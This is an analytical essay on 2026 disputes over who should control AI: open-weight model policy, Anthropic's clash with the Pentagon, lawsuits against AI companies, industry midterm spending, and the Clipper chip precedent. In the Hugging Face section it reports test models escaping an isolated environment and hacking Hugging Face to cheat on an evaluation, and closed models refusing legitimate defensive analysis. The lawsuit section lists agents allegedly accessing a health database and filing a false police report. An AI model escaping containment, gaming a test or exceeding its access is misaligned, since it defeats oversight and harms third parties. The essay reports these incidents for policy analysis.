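The administration's first decision favoured American open models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported on August 4 that a new framework for testing models before release would exempt them. The administration asked only developers of closed models with the strongest hacking abilities to submit them, and submission was formally voluntary. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) noted that the framework did not settle what to do about Chinese models. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unclear which models it covered.

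Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October 15 the government had not put any of the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. Two bills in Congress proposed narrower limits, but neither had become law. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models made by ten named Chinese companies or models substantially derived from them.

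In November the government acted on chips instead. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced a rule to stop users in restricted countries from evading export controls by renting advanced American chips in data centres elsewhere. The rule resembles Amodei's first proposal, but the dispute over open weights may have had little to do with it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had led the campaign for the open letter and was by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

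Meanwhile, some American AI companies were making distillation harder. According to Zhou, Anthropic told users in October that its new defences had cut the reasoning others could extract from its models by 90–99%. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that the companies' defences and the chip rule together threatened Chinese developers' usual methods. The supply of new Chinese open models could therefore shrink without a ban.

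### Power and commercial interest

The open letter's signatories appealed to the fear of concentrated power. They wrote that competition keeps AI's benefits from being "concentrated in a few hands", and that relying on closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". But their argument is mainly about markets. They did not raise Howard's greatest fear, that a faction might capture an AI regulator.

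The signatories are also unlikely representatives of people who distrust powerful companies, since they include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. The Little Tech Association was on the same side as several of the large companies it opposes. Two of its founding members, Y Combinator and Replit, were among the open letter's first signatories, so adding the two campaigns' totals would count some companies twice.

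Companies' commercial interests explain many of their positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Startups want cheap models they can adapt. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has, so free alternatives could reduce their profits as both prepare to go public.

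OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, because they signed even though they sell mostly closed models. One possible explanation is that signing required little of them. The letter opposes "premature" restrictions, so signatories could still support later ones, and it commits nobody to releasing a model. Refusing to sign had a more obvious downside. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, recalls that the absence of the three leading developers quickly became the main news story.

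The charge of regulatory capture is the argument in the dispute that comes closest to the hypothesis. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading developers or their allies suggested banning open-source models. Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic, so his account and the source's could both be true if the suggestions came from other companies or from allies acting on their own.

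A safety rule may be needed even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. A maker of fire doors would profit from a law requiring them, but the law would still protect people in a fire. The White House framework also doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, because if Anthropic and OpenAI had captured the process, they would hardly have accepted a review that applied to them and exempted their American open-weight competitors. That outcome could equally mean that supporters of open models had more influence on the administration.

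### National competition and customers' control

Both sides argued that their policy would help the United States compete with China. The signatories said the country should lead by spreading open AI through its economy, while Amodei wanted it to keep the most powerful AI out of authoritarian hands. A Brookings analysis compares a ban on Chinese models with the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices. According to the analysis, bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

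Some politicians wanted to restrict Chinese models and promote American open ones. In a letter to Lutnick, the Republican senator Tom Cotton warned that American companies were relying more and more on Chinese AI (*Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). In the full text, released by his office, he proposed that the government bar all its contractors from using additional Chinese models and "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem" at home. Positions like his make the dispute hard to use as a test of the hypothesis, because a voter who agreed with him would support banning the strongest open models for being Chinese but might not object to AI that nobody can restrict.

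Supporters of open models also stressed customers' control over their own data. Lambert and Xu make the privacy argument for companies that Gladstein makes for dissidents, and the open letter adds that customers can avoid depending on a single supplier. A business can want open models for these practical reasons without fearing the government. But a business that remembered the June shutdown could also want open weights as a hedge against decisions by a supplier or the government. That is not quite a hedge against capture, because a well-meaning official could also cut off a model.

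### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July gave both sides evidence about security. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the models couldn't distinguish a defender examining malicious code from an attacker writing it.

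The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Uren, it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days. This supports the signatories' claim that defenders need AI they can run and adapt themselves. It also shows that a controller's safety rule can hurt a legitimate user even when nobody has captured the controller.

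But the attack also showed what similar models could do without safeguards, and people can quickly remove safeguards from open-weight models. Uren cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, open models would match July's best closed models between about November 2026 and February 2027. They might need somewhat longer to repeat the attack, because one of the models involved was more capable than any that OpenAI had released.

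A company could solve Hugging Face's problem without publishing weights, for example by giving verified defenders a version with fewer safeguards. But the defenders would have to trust the company to approve them in time, and to keep approving them if they became its competitors.

### Too dangerous to recall

Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by arguing that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They disagree with him about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

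He thinks this may not hold for biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case. He wants tests to settle whether a given model is that dangerous. The letter's strongest examples come from software, so they do little to address this worry.

Critics can still object that compulsory tests would effectively ban some models. Masnick's headline accused Anthropic of wanting "to ban everything that makes them good". Amodei did not say who should run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. If failure prevented a release, the same tests would be harder on open models because strangers can retrain them, which is the reason Howard gave against licensing. The danger may justify that difference, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever set the pass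 mark.

Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar compromise, in which developers release models more or less openly depending on the results of a rigorous risk assessment. It finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a release is safe.

### What a ban could and could not do

In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask whether the government could implement a ban and what it would look like. A ban could greatly reduce American businesses' use of Chinese models, but it would be much less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and foreign governments.

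Khawam argues, also on Lawfare, that once a developer publishes a model's weights, controls can work only "at the right chokepoints". An article in Tech Policy Press identifies two such chokepoints, which are the sites where people download models, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run them. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so most people depend on cloud companies to do it. But some open models are small enough to run on a personal device, and a cloud company abroad might ignore an American ban.

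The measures under discussion would therefore have quite different effects:

| Measure | What it could restrict | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on hosting certain models | Downloads from American sites and use on American cloud computers | Copies that people already have, and hosts abroad |
| Ban on use by the government and its suppliers | Official systems and software sold to agencies | Private use |
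| Limits on access to chips | The training of future Chinese models | Models that developers have already published |
| Compulsory tests before release | New models from developers whom American law can reach | Foreign developers, unless their governments cooperate |

Copies and modified versions would further complicate a ban. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a copy on an American company's own servers, a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The Senate's defence bill addresses such cases by including models that developers make from restricted ones by further training, distillation, compression or merging. To enforce this, an inspector would have to prove where an altered and renamed model came from.

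The Constitution may also limit the government's power to regulate model weights. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the First Amendment protects. If courts ruled that they do, the government would find it much harder to require permission to publish them. Vagle recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, whatever the courts decide. These protections could reassure people who fear that officials would use licensing against their opponents.

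### China's unsettled policy

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the supply of new ones depends partly on the Chinese government. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and asked them to "ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance these aims.

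Chinese officials could stop the country's companies from releasing weights but have so far let them continue. Webster writes that open models benefit China by putting its technology into businesses around the world, helping startups attract investors and staff, and putting pressure on American companies' prices. They also suit developers who lack enough advanced chips to serve every user themselves. When the Little Tech Association wrote a letter opposing a ban, People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) called it "a vote of confidence" in China's open-source AI. The startups had asked for access to useful models, which they could want without trusting the Chinese state.

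Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown. China's online platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, so a dissident with a powerful private model would still struggle to reach many people without being traced. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for one. Uren also mentions reports that the government was considering export limits on new open models, and suspects that frequent releases of very capable ones will soon end.

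This weakens the case for open weights as protection against capture. If the Chinese government stopped new releases, people who relied on Chinese models would be left with ageing ones while closed models improved. They would be free of American companies' control but would depend on an authoritarian government for their next model. American developers could fill the gap, and the startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model in October, but they too could stop publishing weights once it no longer suited their business.

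### How far the public took part

The campaign to protect open weights came almost entirely from the technology industry. Microsoft's list of signatories contains companies and organisations, including nonprofits such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but no individual citizens and apparently no trade unions or consumer groups. Some human rights activists and independent researchers also support open models, though they have professional reasons to know about these models.

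There is little evidence of wider mobilisation. Reporters covering the dispute did not describe a mass petition, or large numbers of public comments to a federal agency or messages to members of Congress. Lambert and Xu wrote their June article for a general audience, but many media outlets turned it down. Three months later, AI safety was a leading political topic, but Hedlin (2026) found in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that policy on open-weight models had still received "surprisingly little attention".

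The most prominent rival campaign also came from insiders. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that on July 28, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist signed that letter, while OpenAI signed the one for open weights. Neither campaign shows how many people outside the industry care about the question.

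The public may have stayed silent for reasons other than indifference. The administration discussed restrictions privately and never published a general ban for people to comment on. Few people lost access to an open model, so most had little to protest. Most people also take no part in disputes over technical rules, even when they have an opinion. Someone who distrusts anyone who might control AI may be especially unlikely to write to a senator, because they expect it to be useless.

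Download counts show that people use a model but not why, so they are weak evidence of support for open models that petitions miss. Uren gives three reasons for American companies to choose Chinese open models: they are cheaper, run on a company's own hardware and have proved capable at cybersecurity. None of these reasons requires distrust of the government. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people are involved, since one engineer can download a model for thousands of customers and an automated system can fetch the same file repeatedly.

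The industry did not ask for uncontrolled AI in its letters either. The Little Tech Association wanted targeted safeguards, and OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models. An enforced ban would be a better test of public opinion. If Hugging Face had to remove the strongest Chinese models, researchers could see whether people with no commercial stake protested, and ask them whether they feared capture, higher prices or the loss of a useful tool.

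## Political evidence: the public when AI companies and the government clash

Few people outside the technology industry took sides over open-weight models, but other disputes in 2026 involved the public more. Americans told pollsters whether they backed Anthropic or the Pentagon. Chatbot subscribers and campaign groups sued AI companies. In November voters elected a new Congress, after groups funded by the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign.

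### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision, and for mass surveillance of Americans.

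In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These dates come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

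Anthropic could insist on its limits only because it controlled the model. If Claude had been open-weight, the Pentagon could have run a copy on its own computers and retrained it to ignore both limits. So people who support open weights because they fear government surveillance would give up one possible protection against it. But that protection is fragile, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms.

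The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other power by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing military work.

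On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the president's administration.

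### Whom the public backed

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 US adults on February 25, the day before Anthropic refused. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, commissioned it. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) polled 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk.

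| View | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees (February) | 67% | 73% | not given | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance (February) | 53% | 58% | not given | 43% |
| Side with Anthropic (March) | 47% | 78% | 60% | 14% |
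| Side with Hegseth (March) | 31% | 4% | 17% | 62% |

The second question asked people to choose between letting companies restrict their technology and requiring them to give the military full access. Only 29% chose full access. Support for the companies was lower than on the first question, probably because the second mentioned harm to national security. The think tank (ITIF) described Democrats' support as "largely steady" between the two questions, although it fell by 15 points.

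Morning Consult found that 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 30% had no opinion on whether supply-chain designations were a good tool. Among those aware of the dispute, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. ITIF's press release attributed the 50% and 35% to Americans in general, but the figures for all adults are probably the 47% and 29% in Morning Consult's list of main results.

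### Support for a limit or for a company?

People who sided with Anthropic may have wanted to limit the government's power without wanting the company to have more. Morning Consult's results on trust support this reading. When adults chose whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose AI companies, 14% chose the military, and 25% were not sure. Since 53% wanted companies to be able to restrict military and surveillance uses, at least 39% (53 − 14) wanted this but did not trust companies most.

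Anthropic's limits were also popular. In the same survey, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. Seventy percent said that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant would violate the Constitution. Many respondents could have backed Anthropic because they agreed with its limits, whatever they thought of a company's right to refuse.

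Neither poll varied the limit, so neither can show how much it mattered. A pollster could ask a random half of the sample about a company that refused to let the military use its AI for missile defence. If support for the company was much lower in that half, people were mainly judging the limits. If it was about the same, they believed in a supplier's right to set its own terms. In March, 42% of voters said that a company should decide how the military uses its software "regardless of what the military wants", when asked a question that named no particular use. Some of them may have had Anthropic's limits in mind, since the dispute was in the news.

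Republicans' poll answers are some evidence that a person can support a limit and still reject a company's right to impose it. In February, 81% of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision to kill, and in the other poll 62% sided with Hegseth. If Republicans in the two polls had similar views, at least 43% (81 + 62 − 100) held both positions. They may have trusted the military to keep humans in charge without a company requiring it, since someone can want the military to be allowed every lawful use of AI without wanting AI to kill autonomously.

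The main objection to Anthropic's position is that an unelected private company had decided what an elected government's military could do, and its owners could change the limits whenever they liked. Some voters made a simpler version of this argument to Change Research. One said a company that accepts $200 million of public money can't dictate how its technology is used, and another compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to eat right-handed.

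Anthropic's supporters can reply that a supplier who refuses a job is not governing anyone. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought AI elsewhere, and much of the dispute was about the further penalty. This argument is convincing when there are many suppliers, but weaker when only two or three companies can build the most capable models. If all of them refused, they would in effect veto part of defence policy.

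Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limits itself. ITIF vice president Daniel Castro argued that lawmakers should openly debate what the military needs from AI and write it into law, and several voters in the March poll also called for rules from Congress. Another 23% wanted the company and the military to work out a compromise. People who chose Anthropic over Hegseth may therefore have disliked both options.

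The public could side with the government or the company in this dispute, but neither option left AI uncontrolled. People who feared the government's use of AI backed a company that promised to restrict that use. The popularity of human control over weapons suggests that few of them would have said nobody should control military AI if they had been asked.

### Two lawsuits against the AI companies

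Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on September 18, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals that leave customers worse off, and the subscribers said a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. They relied mainly on an essay Amodei published on September 12, which urged the industry to cooperate on slowing development, and on public statements of agreement that day from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the subscribers traced the alleged plan to the July letter in which employees of AI companies asked for government help to pace development.

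A court will have to decide whether four executives who publicly support the same idea have made an agreement. Amodei had seen the legal risk and suggested in the essay that the government mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. The companies did not immediately comment on the lawsuit, which was then at its earliest stage.

The subscribers were not asking for AI without rules. They accepted that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and they did not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "spin out of human control" if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety. But if the subscribers win and Congress passes no law, companies may restrain themselves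 less, because a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to the others.

On November 12, four nonprofits went much further and asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen and three smaller organisations: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs cited harmful actions by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI might one day destroy humanity.

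The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta argued that several of the companies' practices are unlawful under the state's Unfair Competition Law, including developing artificial general intelligence and self-improving AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack on Hugging Face and lists further incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control, including one in which an agent gained access to an Australian government health database and one in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court had ruled on the case by November 13, and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

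A court could in principle rule for both groups of plaintiffs, even though one opposes a slowdown and the other demands a halt, because a company that obeys a judge's order has made no agreement with its rivals. Neither group trusts AI companies to decide among themselves how fast to go, and both asked a branch of the state to intervene. But an order to halt would bind only the companies named in the lawsuit, so foreign developers could continue to release open-weight models.

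Neither lawsuit is good evidence of public opinion. The four subscribers want to represent a nationwide class of paying customers, but those customers did not choose to sue, and many may prefer a slowdown to a better chatbot. The nonprofits campaign for online safety and consumer protection, so their demand reflects the views of people who already worry about technology companies.

### What the AI industry spent on the midterms

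AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They mostly used super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Of the two largest networks, Leading the Future favours light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a technology investment firm, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a linked nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans.

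Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted fewer rules for AI had little reason to prefer either man, so the result was not a defeat for Public First's policy.

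The industry then became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent most of its money that autumn on safe seats, so a high overall win rate would be weak evidence of its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main network, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

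White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, listed the results of the competitive races called by the day after the vote. These are the ones with the most AI money:

| Race in November | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 by Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican), and $977,000 by another group for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary | Rutinel won |
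| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 by Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, and $612,000 against her by a group that wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 by Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |

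Stan puts the spending on Graham higher, at $4.8 million, and attributes it to Leading the Future's super PACs. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The Democrats won control of Congress the same night and did well in many places where AI was not a leading issue, so Graham's loss does not by itself show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, reports that billionaires' chosen candidates also lost elsewhere, and that two billionaires lost their own races.

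A candidate's party predicted these results better than a donor's views on AI did. Public First, which wants stronger rules, was on the losing side in Alabama and the winning side in Colorado, and the Democrat won in both. White lists eight Republicans whom AI groups had supported in competitive races at some stage, and seven of them lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Public First had backed in his primary.

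An advertisement in Kansas came closest to raising the fear of capture. In it, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". Roger Marshall, the Republican senator the group supported, lost. His defeat is only slight evidence that the argument failed to persuade people, because AI groups spent just $81,000 on the race and the national swing may have been enough to defeat him.

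### How much AI mattered to voters

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. These findings can both be true, since voters may have several major concerns but only one that matters most. A candidate's views on AI could still sway someone who votes mainly on prices or the president.

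Buchanan's respondents nevertheless wanted action. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Because the question was which industries to crack down on, the answers can't show how many people wanted no crackdown.

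Party loyalty makes the results for candidates especially hard to interpret. CBS News found that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. It may have helped in close races, but millions of people who shared it apparently didn't switch parties over it.

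### Party loyalty in the Anthropic dispute

Loyalty to the president's party probably also explains much of the division over Anthropic. Under Pitlik and Kouba's theory, both parties should have leaned towards Anthropic, because both had less confidence in the government than in companies in Pew Research Center's February survey. Instead, Democrats backed the company by 78% to 4%, and Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its own figures contradict this.

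Republicans may have formed their view after their leaders did. On February 25, Republicans who had heard of the dispute were nearly evenly divided, with 44% calling a penalty necessary and 39% calling it overreach. Two weeks later, after the president and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of endangering national security, Republicans were split by a far wider margin. Some of that change may reflect differences between the polls, since they asked different questions and only the first was limited to people who had heard of the dispute.

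Democrats could be following party loyalty too. In February, 57% of them opposed using emergency laws to force an AI company to cooperate, while 54% of Republicans supported it. Republicans have traditionally been more suspicious than Democrats of government interference in business, so roughly the opposite result would be expected if people were applying a general principle. Many Democrats might support the same order from a president of their own party.

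Independents backed Anthropic by 60% to 17%, which is the best evidence that party loyalty isn't the whole explanation. Many independents lean towards a party, and some may have been reacting to an unpopular president, but a margin this large is hard to explain by loyalty alone.

### Votes without party labels

Local ballot measures avoid much of this problem because people vote on a policy, not a candidate. In November, the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 such contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have applied to other kinds of development.

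Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that Democrats and Republicans in the areas that restricted data centres did not vote very differently on the restrictions. Most Republicans in the exit polls also opposed a data centre near them, so this agreement probably isn't limited to a few towns. It suggests that distrust of the AI industry can unite people who were divided over the Anthropic dispute, at least when supporting restrictions doesn't mean opposing their own party.

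These voters used local government to restrain technology companies, as the rival hypothesis predicts. In doing so, they may have given up the tax revenue and construction work that a data centre can bring. That makes their votes more convincing than poll answers, which require people to give up nothing.

But the measures were about buildings, not who should control AI. Mills reports that people worried about electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, some also wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance or let companies collect more of their personal information. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI did than about a world that seemed "less and less in their control". Residents who wanted cheaper electricity, feared surveillance or wanted to stop advanced AI altogether would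 all have voted the same way. So would someone who hoped that fewer giant data centres would leave more room for small, decentralised AI projects.

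## Earlier cases: encryption, nuclear power and central bank digital money

The disputes of 2026 are unfinished, so nobody knows yet what kind of control over AI they will lead to. Three older disputes in the United States are further along. In each, the public or its representatives distrusted whoever would control a technology, but the results were very different.

### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with legal authority for a wiretap. The government would store a copy of every chip's key, a system officials called key escrow. The White House described the programme as voluntary and promised that "two independent entities" would hold the keys (*Statement by the Press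 Secretary*, 1993).

The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) explained how the system would work:

1. Each chip had its own key, made of two components. Two agencies, known as escrow agents, each stored one component.
2. Investigators who came across an encrypted call during a wiretap sent both agents a written request. It gave the chip's serial number and certified that the wiretap was lawful.
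3. Each agent sent its component to the investigators, whose equipment combined the two and decoded the calls.
4. When the wiretap's authorisation ended, the equipment could no longer decode calls from that chip.

One component of a Clipper key was useless without the other, so a corrupt official at one agency would have learned nothing about the key from the component held there. For example, if a key is the last digit of the sum of two secret numbers, someone who knows that one of the numbers is 4 still can't rule out any digit from 0 to 9.

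However, the two escrow agents belonged to the Commerce and Treasury departments, which both answered to the president. The division therefore gave little protection against a president who wanted to misuse the keys. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, warned the Senate in 1996 that very bad people sometimes win elections. He said that, with the wrong technology, a government run by such people could watch all its opponents and might be "the last government we ever elect". He had released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), in 1991, which gave no keys to the government.

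### The 1994 poll

*Who Should Keep the Keys?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1994) reported a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in which two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving the police's ability to conduct wiretaps. After learning about the Clipper chip, 80% opposed it.

At least 13% of respondents (80 − 67) therefore opposed the chip without putting privacy first. They may have agreed with critics who said that criminals would use other phones, or that hackers might steal the keys. The article doesn't say how the pollsters described the chip, and their wording probably affected the answers a great deal. "A chip that lets the government listen to your calls" would have attracted more opposition than "a chip that protects your calls from everyone except police with a warrant".

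Opponents of the chip did not necessarily want encryption that the police could never break, since they could be content with an ordinary telephone, which police could already tap. But the campaign reached well beyond industry. A petition by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gathered 45,000 signatures, whereas the campaign for open-weight models in 2026 seems to have had no comparable petition.

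Supporters of the chip thought its opponents distrusted everyone. One supporter, quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), complained of people who would not trust the escrow agents, the courts, the officials in charge "or anybody else for that matter". If this description was fair, these opponents resembled the people in the hypothesis, who distrust every controller and so prefer to have none.

The government gave people another reason for distrust. Throughout 1994, the administration told the public it had no plans to control encryption within the country. But according to MIT's *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, documents released in August 1995 revealed that the FBI had concluded in 1993 that the Clipper plan could succeed only if the law banned other kinds of encryption.

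### Why key escrow failed

Public distrust was only one reason key escrow failed. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) says that the Clipper chip's "final death blow" came in May 1994, when the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it. But officials kept proposing other forms of key escrow until 1997, so the flaw can't explain why they gave up the whole policy.

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including former officials, lobbyists and privacy campaigners. They concluded that the administration gave up mainly because the technology industry feared losing foreign customers, who would not buy products that American agencies could unlock. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, recalled that officials found it easier to listen to industry's arguments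 than to arguments about privacy. Richard George of the National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed, and thought the administration gave up because so much of the country was angry about privacy.

The interviews took place more than 20 years after the events, and the lobbyists had reason to remember their work as decisive. But even Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, doubted that privacy groups could have won alone. Industry also argued that foreign customers distrusted the American government, so it is hard to separate commercial interest from distrust.

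The administration did try a different controller, proposing in July 1996 that private companies hold the keys. In October it offered to let firms export somewhat stronger encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with recoverable keys. More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to work on such products, but it is unclear from the Jarvis and Martin interviews how many intended to deliver them. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it, which ended hopes of an international system.

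### What happened after the government gave up

In September 1999 the White House lifted nearly all limits on exporting consumer encryption products. Kehl and colleagues credit strong encryption with making online banking, electronic medical records and online tax filing possible. Ordinary people benefited without needing to understand encryption or distrust anyone.

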